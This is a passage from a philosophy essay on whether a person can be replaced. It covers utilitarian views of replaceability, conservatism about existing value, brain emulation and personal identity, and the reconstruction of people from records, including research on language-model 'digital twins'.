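Classical utilitarians reach a similar view more directly, since they hold that an act is right if it produces at least as much happiness as any alternative. If Anna died painlessly and a newcomer had all the happiness that Anna would have had, the total would be the same. Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, compared people on this view to receptacles, since it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as its contents go into another without spilling. John Rawls objected that utilitarians do not take seriously the distinction between persons.

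Chappell's *Value Receptacles* defends utilitarians against this charge, partly by revising what they value. It suggests that death is bad because it cuts short people's plans and projects, as well as preventing future happiness. If so, replacing Anna with someone marginally happier would make things worse. But if the newcomer were much happier, the extra happiness could still outweigh the loss of her plans.

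Chappell also distinguishes valuing happiness as such from valuing it because it is good for the person who has it. Suppose a utilitarian became convinced that some pain was good in itself for Bob. She would still want to get rid of it if she wanted only to reduce the amount of pain in the world, but not if she wanted to reduce pain for Bob's sake. Chappell calls the second attitude welfarism and thinks utilitarians should adopt it.

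Even a welfarist might treat people as interchangeable. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough anti-venom to save only one of two poison victims. Because total welfare will be the same either way, she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks her indifference is a deep moral mistake. Connie should be torn, because each victim gives her a separate reason to act, and whichever she saves, she should regret not saving the other. Indifference would be fine if she were choosing between a massage for her left foot and an equally pleasant one for her right.

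Chappell traces the difference to the structure of Connie's wants. She has a single want, for as much welfare as possible, and each person's welfare matters to her only as part of the total. A better utilitarian would want Anna's, Ben's and Clara's welfare separately, and give them equal weight. Chappell calls this "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism.

The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that Connie's attitude makes no sense. Total welfare is just everyone's welfare taken together, he argued, so she can't value the whole for its own sake without valuing the parts for their own sake too. Chappell (2018), in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, answers that one thing can be a means to another by being part of it, not only by causing it. Someone who wants pleasure in general can value each particular pleasure as part of that whole without caring which ones she gets. This seems right, since many people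 value the money in their bank account without caring about any particular pound.

But the reply mainly concerns how utilitarians should feel. Chappell's utilitarian would still replace Anna if the newcomer's life were good enough. Unlike Connie, she would regret it for Anna's sake, but Anna would die in both cases. Chappell allows that critics may still think utilitarians do the wrong things, and he leaves open whether we should favour people who already exist over happier people we could create.

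Chappell's discussion does suggest a difference between replacing an existing person and failing to create a new one. A utilitarian who has never heard of Harry can't want his welfare in particular, but she can want the welfare of people unknown to her. Chappell treats this general want as a placeholder for the separate wants she would have if she knew them. It can't be a placeholder for wants about people who may never exist, because there may be nobody for those wants to be about. Chappell says she can still have separate wants that Bill have a happy child and that Max have one, but perhaps only for the world's sake, not for either child's. A utilitarian who replaces Anna therefore acts against something she wants for Anna's own sake. If she doesn't create the newcomer, there is nobody for whose sake she should regret it.

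### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a general bias towards valuable things that already exist. He thinks we have reason to keep them even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He argues that if you happily replaced a fine statue with a slightly finer one, you would show that you had never valued the statue itself, only the amount of value in it.

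Cohen distinguishes valuing something as the particular valuable thing it is from valuing it because of its special relation to you. Ben's attachment to Anna is at least partly of the second kind. The first kind doesn't depend on any relationship, so it could give even a stranger a reason not to replace her. Chappell, discussing Cohen's view in *Question of Conservatism* (2008), gives the example of a teenager who would have done better to wait before having a child. Cohen's view implies that once her son is born, even impartial spectators should be glad that he exists, for a reason they didn't have before his birth. This fits the common reaction to Mary's case, that she should have waited but should now cherish Mariette.

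Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, replies that people who want to produce the most value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of what makes it valuable. An old building might be worth more than a handsomer new one because of what happened there. This works well for buildings but less well for people, because Anna may have no historical importance, and it would be odd if that made her easier to replace.

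In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2022) distinguishes three explanations of the intuition that we should preserve what exists, and favours one he calls object-affecting conservatism. The name recalls the idea that what is bad must be bad for someone. For people, at least, that idea naturally explains the intuition, because dying is bad for Anna, but never being created isn't bad for anyone.

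A bias towards what exists must have some limit, so a good enough replacement might still outweigh it. The bias also applies to whatever exists at the time. If someone wrongly replaced Anna, Ben and Clara with three strangers, the strangers would then be existing people of value, and the same bias would count against getting rid of them, even if doing so could somehow bring the others back. That seems right about the strangers, but it means that somebody with only this bias would have no lasting preference for Anna.

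### Humanity as a single lineage

People can also care de re about humanity itself, a particular thing with a long history whose members come and go. This differs from caring about Anna, Ben and everyone else now alive, and from wanting there to be people of a certain kind. Someone who cares about humanity in this way might accept that everyone now alive will eventually die, and welcome children not yet born, but reject similar beings from another planet as a replacement.

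The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife* that the survival of humanity matters to us more than we realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In an interview for Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), he says that a cancer researcher who knew this would quite likely no longer find the research worth doing. The asteroid would also kill the researcher's friends and family, so Scheffler adds a case in which nobody dies early but no more people are born because everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. According to the book's review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the assumption is that this would cause widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair".

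If Scheffler is right, people care a great deal about strangers who don't exist yet. But we can't tell from his two cases whether they care about the lineage or only want there to be people, because in both cases nobody comes after us. To tell, we need a case in which somebody does come after us but isn't descended from us in the ordinary way. The philosopher John Danaher, writing about the book for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), defines Scheffler's "collective afterlife" as the continued existence of "human-like beings", and says that this wording is his own addition. The wording matters because beings from another planet could be human-like.

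Suppose humanity dies out through infertility, and ten thousand years later machines create a new human population. A cancer researcher might be content if the newcomers found her papers and used them, because she wanted her work to help people with cancer and it did. Someone who had spent her life handing down a language she learned from her grandmother might not be content, even if the newcomers learned it from recordings.

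These reactions match a disagreement about why Scheffler's conclusion might be true. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, reports that Scheffler's main reason is that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the good of later people. Metz thinks our attachment to humanity explains the conclusion better. Contribution seems to require only that somebody benefits, whereas attachment may be to one thing in particular, as Ben's is to Anna.

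Whether the new population would continue humanity depends partly on what a species is. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual and not a kind. Gold is a kind, so if all the gold in the universe vanished and a star later made more, it would still be gold. On their view, a species is more like a family, because animals belong to it by descent. If birds exactly like dodos evolved from some other pigeon, they would not be dodos.

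The philosopher Philip Kitcher disagreed. One of his examples was an all-female species of lizard that began when two other species interbred. If those lizards died out and the same cross produced lizards like them again, he thought it would be reasonable to say the species had returned. His example suggests that being the same species does not always require an unbroken line of descent.

If Ghiselin and Hull are right, the answer depends on how the machines make the new humans. If they thaw frozen embryos, the children have human parents, and the line of descent is intact despite a long gap between births. If the machines invent human-like beings without using anything from us, the line has ended, however close the resemblance. A population whose DNA the machines assemble from stored genome data is harder to classify. Human genomes would be among the causes of theirs, but no human cell would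 have developed into any of them. Someone who agrees with Parfit that the cause doesn't matter may see this as an unusual form of descent, while someone who rejects a Replica of Anna may see it as a copy of humanity.

If Kitcher is right, the newcomers could be human in all three cases. But somebody attached to humanity's history could agree that they were human and still think the history had ended. She might even feel closer to non-human heirs who kept our libraries and carried on our arguments than to human children who had been raised by machines and had never heard of us.

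Care for the lineage would do little for Anna, because a few thousand survivors could continue humanity without a gap, and she would not have to be one of them.

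## Whether an emulation made from a brain scan is the same person

An emulation of Anna has a better claim to be her than any happy stranger does, because it would be made from a scan of her brain. The strength of that claim depends partly on engineering and partly on what it takes for a person to continue existing.

### From a brain to a running model

Suppose Anna is dying and asks a company, some decades from now, to emulate her. The company would have to take five steps:

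1. Preserve her brain before it decays. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes two methods, which technicians can combine. One is to cool the tissue below −130 °C so that it sets as a glass. The other is to treat it with aldehydes, chemicals that link its molecules together into a gel.
2. Scan it, slice by slice, under a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images of a human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or about two billion one-terabyte hard drives.
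3. Build a wiring diagram. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, where neurons connect, and people correct its mistakes.
4. Fit the parameters, the numbers that determine how readily each neuron fires and how strongly it affects its neighbours.
5. Run the model, with a real or simulated body to supply sights and sounds, and with rules for how the connections change as Anna learns.

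The emulation might stop being specific to Anna when the company fits its parameters. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons well but reveal little about the molecules that determine how neurons behave. Recordings of Anna's living brain would help, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to keep recording only a small share of the cells in large brains for the foreseeable future. The company would probably have to fill the gaps with measurements from other people's neurons, so parts of the emulation would be typical of humans rather than specific to Anna. That may not matter if nearly everything distinctive about her is in the wiring, but nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

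### What researchers had achieved by late 2026

The largest complete wiring diagram of a brain comes from a male fruit fly. The diagram covers 166,700 neurons, including those of the nerve cord that carries signals to the body, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to make, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Anna's brain has about half a million times as many neurons. By autumn 2025, researchers had mapped only fragments of mammal brains, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The largest was a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex containing about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of about the same size made up less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

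Brain simulations can be much larger than brain maps. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that researchers ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and announced in November 2025. They built the model from databases of mouse cell types and connections, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), rather than from a scan of one mouse, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

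The fly models start from a particular animal. In March 2026 a San Francisco company called Eon Systems showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself, controlled by 139,255 model neurons wired like those of a real fly. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) points out that it can't form memories. After the male fly's map came out in September, people online connected it to video games, and some worried that they were torturing an uploaded fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". His *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) explains that the map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. An influential model from 2024 gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all the connections by a single number, found by trial and error.

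It is impressive that such a crude model can produce any recognisable behaviour. But fly brains are very alike, and Mineault notes that their wiring accounts for much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A model that grooms like a fly is good enough for someone who wants any fly. Nobody has shown that such a model behaves like the individual fly it came from, and Ben would need an emulation shown to behave like Anna in particular.

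In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reported estimates that emulation of a whole fruit fly or young zebrafish brain could be three to eight years away, and emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

### Memory in preserved brains

An emulation of Anna can remember Ben only if her preserved brain still holds her memories of him. For *What are memories made of?* (2025), Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this between August and October 2024. Thirty-three were specialists in engrams, the physical traces of memories, and the other 279 had contributed to a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

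The survey described a laboratory animal whose brain had been preserved under ideal conditions with both aldehydes and cold. Respondents gave a median probability of 41 percent that the brain "would retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". They also considered an emulation made from a detailed map of one animal's brain and recordings from other animals of the same species. They gave a median probability of 40 percent that this emulation could in theory accurately reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers had also recorded from the original animal's brain cells.

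Answers to the question about decoding clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the median of 41 percent lies between two camps. The answers about decoding and emulation were also surprisingly close. As the researchers point out, decoding one memory should take far less information than reproducing all the behaviour that depends on an animal's memory. Either many respondents think that memories survive preservation together or not at all, or they didn't distinguish the questions very carefully. Only 12 percent of the engram specialists and 7 percent of the conference group responded, but the invitation didn't mention preservation, which makes it less likely that the replies came mainly from enthusiasts for it.

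In October 2025, a later survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, put a related question to 334 US physicians recruited through an online platform, 150 of them in primary care. The physicians imagined an elderly patient who wanted preservation and received it within minutes of a cardiac arrest. Tests then showed that the brain's structure was intact down to the synapses. The physicians gave a median probability of 25.5 percent that "a significant amount of the neurally-encoded information" for long-term memory and personality remained, such that reviving the patient might be technologically possible, even in the distant future.

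The round figures of 40 and 25 percent are estimates of how much information would survive if preservation went perfectly, not the odds that a preserved person will come back. Preservation often won't go perfectly, because under current law it can't begin until doctors have declared the patient dead. One of the three researchers also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, whose name refers to this kind of preservation. That doesn't invalidate the answers, but it is a reason to look closely at how the researchers worded the questions. The doctors' question assumes that whoever wakes up would be "this patient", and neither survey provides evidence about that.

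### Three ways an emulation could disappoint Ben

Suppose the company runs the emulation, and it greets Ben in Anna's voice. It might not be conscious, in which case nobody is greeting him. It might be conscious but be someone else. Or it might not match Anna closely enough, with her laugh but only half her memories. An emulation could have more than one of these faults, but they prevent it from satisfying different kinds of care.

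If the emulation isn't conscious, it satisfies almost no kind of care about people. It can't be a flourishing Anna, because nothing can go well or badly for it. It also doesn't continue her mental life, which is what Parfit thought mattered instead of survival. Even someone who only wants there to be flourishing people, whoever they are, doesn't get what they want, because the emulation doesn't add one. But an employer who wants reports written the way Anna wrote them would still get them.

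If the emulation is conscious but is not Anna, it fails to satisfy only one kind of care, de re care for Anna herself. Someone who accepts Parfit's view that identity is not what matters has no reason to object. Even if emulations were proved conscious, Ben would still not know whether this one was his friend.

Inaccuracy in an emulation matters most to de dicto care for someone who continues Anna's psychology, because a poor match continues less of it. It doesn't matter to a wish for flourishing people, provided that the emulation is happy. It doesn't always defeat de re care either, since Ben would still visit Anna in hospital if a stroke took half of her memories. But Anna would still have her body and most of her brain after the stroke. An emulation has neither, so the claim that it is Anna rests mostly on its match to her mind, and errors weaken that claim.

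An emulation that starts out accurate might also become less accurate over time. If, like Eon's fly, it lacked rules for changing its connections, it might remember Ben's wedding but forget each of his visits. If its rules for learning were slightly wrong, it might pass every test in the first week but have a noticeably different character ten years later.

Ben could detect some of this by asking questions. If the emulation can't say where they met, it is inaccurate. But answering every question correctly would not show that it was conscious or that it was Anna, because an exact emulation would give the same answers even if it were neither.

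The philosopher David Chalmers has an influential argument that a good emulation would be conscious. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, he imagines replacing someone's neurons one by one with artificial parts that do exactly the same job. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying that sunsets look as red as ever. If the finished system isn't conscious, then her consciousness must either have vanished when a single neuron was replaced or have faded gradually while she sincerely went on describing it as vivid. Chalmers thinks it is much more plausible that she stays conscious throughout.

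Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who trained as a biologist, thinks that consciousness may depend on what brains are made of. He points out that a computer model of photosynthesis doesn't make sugar, however accurate it is. This shows that some processes can't be reproduced by simulating them, but it doesn't show that consciousness is one of them, since a simulated calculation is still a calculation. Chalmers's argument is harder for his opponents to answer, because they have to say what happens to the woman describing the sunset, but it doesn't rule out their answer.

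### Five tests of identity

Assume from now on that the emulation is conscious and exact, so that only its identity is in doubt. Whether it is Anna may depend on how it is made. The company could destroy her brain while scanning it and then run one emulation. It could instead use a future scanner that leaves her unharmed, or replace her neurons gradually, as in Chalmers's example. Finally, it could destroy her brain in the scan and run two emulations at once.

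According to animalism, Anna is a living human animal, and she lasts as long as that animal's life does. A computer process isn't a later stage of that life. Gradually replacing her brain with an artificial one might not end her life, because people can live with artificial hearts and perhaps could live with artificial brains. Some animalists would make an exception for the brainstem, which keeps the rest of the body going. But if the company later moved the artificial brain to a computer and let the body die, Anna would be dead.

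Others think that a person goes wherever her brain goes. This view makes better sense of brain transplants, but it still doesn't make the emulation the same person. A scanner copies information from the brain, usually after the brain has been sliced, and leaves the brain itself behind. On this view, whether Anna survives gradual replacement depends on whether an organ made entirely of artificial parts can be the same brain she was born with.

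On psychological views, whether Anna survives depends on whether her memories, intentions and character continue. If they must continue through their normal cause, the working of a living brain, then a scan does not preserve her. Gradual replacement is harder to classify, because at each step the existing brain is still almost entirely responsible for sustaining her memories.

If psychological continuity with any cause is enough for identity, a single emulation of Anna made by a destructive scan is Anna. But one person can't be identical to two, so defenders of this view usually add the condition that nobody else continues her as well. Applied strictly, the condition implies that if the scan leaves Anna unharmed and somebody in another building starts the emulation while she is at lunch, the woman eating lunch is no longer Anna. Most people would want to say that she is, and that the emulation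 isn't.

Nozick's theory gives a reason for saying so. In his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, he proposed that a later person is Anna if he or she grew out of Anna, resembles her closely enough, and is a closer continuation of her than anyone else is. He illustrated this with an imaginary history of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Three of its twenty members reach Istanbul and keep meeting. They believe the others are dead and announce that they are the Vienna Circle. After the war, they learn that nine other members have been meeting in America all along. Nozick thought that the American group was the Vienna Circle, but that the Istanbul group would have been if the American group hadn't existed.

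In the same way, Anna at lunch is a closer continuation than the emulation, because she has the same body and brain as well as the same psychology. If she had died in the scanner, the emulation might have been the closest continuation left. The table shows whether the emulation is Anna according to each view.

| What Anna's survival requires | Destructive scan, one emulation | Scan that leaves her unharmed | Gradual replacement | Destructive scan, two emulations |
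|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same living animal | No | No | Perhaps, while her body lives | Neither is |
| The same brain | No | No | Only if an artificial organ can be the same brain | Neither is |
| Psychological continuity with its normal cause | No | No | Only if working replacement parts count as normal | Neither is |
| Psychological continuity with any cause, and no branching | Yes | No, and strictly the original isn't either | Yes | Neither is |
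| Being the closest continuation | Yes, if close enough | No, the original is closer | Yes, if close enough | Neither is, if they tie |

Under all of these views, the emulation is not Anna while she is still alive and well. An emulation that runs alongside her is at best a companion to her, and Ben would not lose Anna if somebody deleted it.

Views on which a single emulation can be the original person are harder to defend when there are two. Companies keep backups of important data, so suppose a technician mistakenly starts Anna's backup on a second machine. On Nozick's theory, the two emulations now tie as her closest continuer, and Anna no longer exists. The second Replica on Io raises the same problem, and computers would make such cases easy to produce. Parfit wouldn't be troubled, but Ben wants Anna herself, and he would have to accept that somebody could end her existence without changing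 the emulation that was already running.

One way to avoid the problem is to say that both emulations are Anna, because a person is something abstract, like a novel. Anna could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that mind uploading is possible only if this is true. He adds that the leading theories of personal identity are incompatible with uploading, insofar as they treat the mind as one concrete, individual thing. A defender of Nozick would reply that a particular person can continue in new material, but would then have to explain how this differs from making a new person to an old design. If Goldwater is right, emulation is a serious problem for Ben, because he thought he was friends with a particular individual (a token), and the Anna who survives is something abstract (a type).

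*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* describes a related problem for people who hope to live on as emulations. These people argue that uploading is possible because a person is just a set of psychological or physical patterns. But if Parfit is right, the theory that would let Anna survive as an emulation would also make her survival less important. Johnston's defence of ordinary concern could avoid this problem, since it would let Anna accept that she is a pattern and still want that pattern to continue.

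### Chalmers on surviving an upload

Chalmers's 2010 paper also contains the best-known arguments for and against the view that people would survive uploading. The argument against survival starts with a man called Dave, whose brain is scanned without being harmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings: BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer.

1. When the scan leaves the original unharmed, DigiDave is not Dave.
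2. If DigiDave is not Dave then, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original either.
3. So when the scan destroys the original, DigiDave is not Dave, and Dave has died.

Most people accept the first premise, since it seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends. The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases, and it is hard to see how destroying a brain could turn him into Dave. Anyone who accepts Nozick's theory will reject the second premise, because on that theory whether DigiDave is Dave depends on whether a closer continuation exists.

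In the argument for survival, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same job. After 100 months, none of the original is left.

1. Each month, the man after the operation is the same person as the man before it.
2. If that is true every month, the man after 100 months is Dave.
3. So Dave survives gradual uploading.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c. So the doubter has to reject the first premise and say that in some month the surgeons killed Dave, even though he talked to them before and after. If the doubter objects that 1 percent is a lot of brain, Chalmers can make the steps smaller until each one replaces a single neuron. People lose neurons all the time, and no one thinks that it kills them.

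This makes gradual replacement the hardest case for anyone who thinks uploading is death. Most of the usual grounds for doubt are missing. No rival has a better claim to be Dave, and he never exists only as a file or loses consciousness. Grau's complaint that a duplicate has only a copied history is also hard to apply. If Anna had the operations, Ben could visit her every month and would share a real history with the woman he met on each visit.

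A doubter's best reply is that the argument resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap. There may be no exact month in which Dave dies, just as there is no exact grain at which the heap disappears, but he could still be dead by the end. Chalmers answers that it isn't clear why we should think Dave is slowly dying rather than surviving. He adds that if replacing Dave's parts slowly kills him, perhaps the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us. The doubter can respond that living cells replace their molecules with more of the same kind, while the surgeons replace living cells with circuits. That difference matters a great deal to an animalist, but much less to someone who thinks that Dave is whoever has his stream of consciousness.

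Chalmers then speeds up the process. If Dave can survive replacement over 100 months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, or even a few minutes. In the limit, surgeons replace his whole brain at once, which looks much like destroying it and running a copy. So if Dave survives gradual replacement, perhaps he also survives a destructive scan.

This step is weaker, because a single new neuron joins a brain that is still working, whereas replacing everything at once leaves nothing for the new parts to join. A person could therefore reasonably accept gradual replacement and refuse a destructive scan. Similarly, a choir can remain the same choir if it replaces all its singers over thirty years, but not if it dismisses them all at once and hires strangers who know the songs. Someone who is certain that a destructive scan is death could also use the comparison between fast and slow replacement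 to conclude that the slow version is death too, although they would then have to explain when Dave died.

Chalmers is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and less sure that they would survive a destructive scan. But gradual replacement couldn't fully help Anna once her brain was preserved, because the best argument that people survive it relies on consciousness continuing without a break, and a preserved brain isn't conscious. She would have to start the process while she was alive, and nobody has invented the artificial neurons it would require.

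If Anna is certain to die soon, she may reasonably choose preservation and a scan despite these doubts, because she would lose little except money and perhaps a few last days if the emulation turned out to be someone else. If she were healthy, a destructive scan would risk decades of her life on a disputed theory of identity. Even if the theory was wrong, the emulation would sincerely report that everything had gone well.

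## Whether a person can be brought back from records or recreated later

If nobody preserves Anna's brain, no future scanner can read it. But she will still leave letters, photographs, recordings, medical files and friends who remember her, and somebody might one day use these to build a woman who talks and acts as she did. There are two reasons to doubt that this woman would be Anna. The records may hold too little information to make her like Anna. Even if she is very like Anna, she may have the wrong kind of causal link to her, because the likeness came through an archive and a builder's guesses instead of a living brain.

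Either problem can occur without the other. A woman who happened to match Anna exactly would have no link to her. If Anna developed advanced dementia, she would still have an unbroken link to her younger self but would no longer be much like her.

### How much information the records contain

According to *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2023), specifying the connections in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, might take at least 10¹⁵ (a million billion) bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. Rough arithmetic gives a similar figure. The cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and identifying one of them takes about 33 bits. If each neuron connects to 3,000 others, listing all the connections takes 10 billion × 3,000 × 33 bits, or about 10¹⁵. That list would not include the strength of each connection.

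We can compare this with what Anna might leave behind. Suppose that a word of text takes 50 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store one uncompressed, and that an hour of video takes a gigabyte.

| Record | Approximate bits | Compared with 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| A two-hour interview of 6,500 words | 300,000 | One part in 3 billion |
| A lifetime's writing, at a generous 10 million words | 500 million | One part in 2 million |
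| Every word she speaks in 70 years, at 15,000 a day | 20 billion | One part in 50,000 |
| Video of every waking hour for 70 years | 3 × 10¹⁵ | Three times as many |

Each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. Anna's writings could therefore halve the number of possible wiring diagrams 500 million times, but getting down to one would take about 10¹⁵ halvings, so an astronomical number of different brains would fit everything she ever wrote.

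A record with too few bits can't determine Anna's wiring, but having plenty of bits doesn't guarantee that it can, as the last row shows. Seventy years of video contain more bits than the wiring diagram, but most of them describe things like wallpaper and coats, and none directly records what Anna was thinking when she said nothing.

A builder would also need fewer than the estimated 10¹⁵ bits. Human brains have much in common, and a builder who knows how they develop doesn't have to learn the common parts from Anna's letters. Much of the remaining detail may make no difference to who she is, since the connections in her brain change constantly without turning her into somebody else. Nobody knows how many bits the builder would still need, so the estimate doesn't rule out a good reconstruction.

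Some facts about Anna will be lost, though, however clever the builder is, because they left no evidence. Suppose that when she was nine she broke a vase, blamed the cat and never told anyone. She still thinks about it sometimes, but it has never affected anything she has written or said. A woman without that memory could have left exactly the same records.

### What models built from records can do

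Nobody has built a conscious reconstruction of anyone, but researchers have used records to make language models answer questions as particular people would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 US adults for their life stories and their views on social issues, in interviews of about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to imitate that person. The 2024 results were much better than those of simulations given only facts such as a person's age, race and politics. The researchers have since repeated the work with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the following figures come from that version.

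To measure the match, they compared each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, with the simulation's answers:

- Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3 percent of the time.
- Simulations that knew only demographic facts were right 60.4 percent of the time.
- Simulations that used the interview were right 69.4 percent of the time.
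- Simulations that used both the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions were right 72.8 percent of the time.
- People gave the same answer as before 79.5 percent of the time when the researchers asked them again two weeks later.

The simulations with the most information closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the common answer and matching people as well as people matched themselves. They did this partly by capturing what was individual about each person. In a check on 200 participants, the simulations agreed with the person 73 percent of the time, but with a simulation that knew nothing about that person only 64 percent of the time.

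Other results suggest that a simulation can do this without capturing much of how someone thinks. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come from a few broad facts, which the model combines with general information about people. For example, if a participant mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews also didn't help predict what people did in games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Park and colleagues found that none of these simulations predicted those choices better than guessing the average.

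Many researchers call such simulations "digital twins", and the choice of measure can make a twin look much better than it is. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara each rate how much they enjoy holidays, spiders and filling in tax forms, and all three rate holidays far above the rest. A twin that gave everybody the same average ratings would correlate well with each person across the three questions, even though it used no information specific to any of them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) instead compares people on one question at a time, which tests whether the people who rate spiders highest also have the twins that rate spiders highest. By this measure, detailed information about individuals improved the twins, but the correlation was still modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

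Personality tests can mislead in a similar way. If most people score near the middle on a trait, a model can keep its average error low by guessing the middle for everybody. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) therefore tested whether models given a person's own writing did better than a default guess, and whether they also worked for people with unusually high or low scores. In many setups the models stayed close to the default. GPT-4, a 2023 model, was the most convincing exception, but its success was limited. Park and colleagues got better results with a newer model, so some of this weakness may come from particular models rather than the method.

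These tests are also easier than reconstructing someone who has died, because the builder can't conduct a two-hour interview with a dead person and has to work with whatever records survive. *InterviewSim* (2026) comes closer to that situation because it uses archived public interviews, but it notes that the field lacks data sets and evaluation protocols for simulating real individuals at scale.

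Even a perfect score would not show that a model matched Anna's mind. The answers to 150 multiple-choice questions contain only a few hundred bits, and different causes can produce the same answers. Park and colleagues' main simulations used one model for all 1,052 people and changed only the text it received. The model is like an actor who has read Anna's file. He may predict her views on marriage very well, but he doesn't have her memories or desires.

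A defender of reconstruction could say that prediction would be better evidence if the tests were much harder. To predict what Anna would say and do for years, in situations unlike anything in her file, a model might have to reproduce much of how she thinks. That seems plausible, but a survey of attitudes is a far easier test.

### The burned manuscript

Complete information about an original may not be enough to recreate it. In *The Possibility of Resurrection* (1978), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They say that Arians, members of a rival Christian movement, burned it in 457 and that God remade it in 458. Van Inwagen replies that not even God could have done this. God could have made a perfect copy, but Augustine died before the copy existed and so never touched it.

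One of the monks suggests that God gathered the original atoms and put them back in their old places. Van Inwagen answers that the ink would then be where it is because God put it there, not because Augustine did. He compares this to a father who accidentally knocks down his daughter's house of blocks and puts every block back where it was. The father could not truthfully tell a visitor that this is the house his daughter built that morning.

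Van Inwagen thinks the same is true of people. The atoms in Anna's body are where they are because of the processes that keep her alive. If her body burned and God reassembled the atoms, they would be in place because of a miracle, and the woman they formed would be somebody new. He also argues that having the same atoms can't be enough. Perhaps none of the atoms in his body now were there when he was ten. If the same atoms were enough, God could collect the old ones and rebuild the boy, and the man and the boy could each truthfully say to the other, "You are me," which van Inwagen thinks is impossible.

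The story shows that the causal link is a separate problem from incomplete information, because God presumably knew everything about the manuscript. The old manuscript contributed to the new one in the way that a building contributes to a blueprint and the blueprint to a second building. Zimmerman (1999) explains in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival* that van Inwagen thinks this is the wrong sort of contribution. On his view, a person continues only if her life keeps itself going directly, which it doesn't do if the chain passes through a blueprint in God's mind or the memory of a teleporter. A reconstruction from letters has the same fault, and the letters also leave out far more information about the person.

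The best reply to van Inwagen is that his choice of a manuscript as the example favors his conclusion. We call something Augustine's manuscript because he wrote it, so nothing made after his death could qualify. It is less obvious that being Anna depends on history in the same way. A scholar who wanted to know what Augustine thought would also be delighted with God's copy, because the text is the same. Parfit could say that what matters about people is more like the text than the handwriting. Ben could say the opposite, but the story doesn't prove him right.

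In 1978, van Inwagen suggested that God might secretly remove each person's corpse, or just the brain, at the moment of death and leave a likeness to rot in its place. He first thought this was the only way God could raise the dead, but later changed his mind, as *Conceivability, possibility and the resurrection of material beings* (Atkinson, 2016) recounts. In a 1997 postscript, he recalled the physicist Lord Kelvin, who insisted that the sun could not have shone for more than 20 million years. Kelvin's calculations were correct, but he didn't know about nuclear energy. Van Inwagen allowed that there might likewise be ways of raising the dead that he lacked the concepts to imagine.

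In Zimmerman's alternative, a dying body miraculously jumps somewhere safe at the last minute. He compares this to a cartoon character who escapes a falling lift by jumping just before it lands.

These suggestions are of little use to a builder who has only Anna's letters and starts work fifty years after her cremation. They require God to save something of her, or her body to jump, before the body is beyond saving.

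### Swampman

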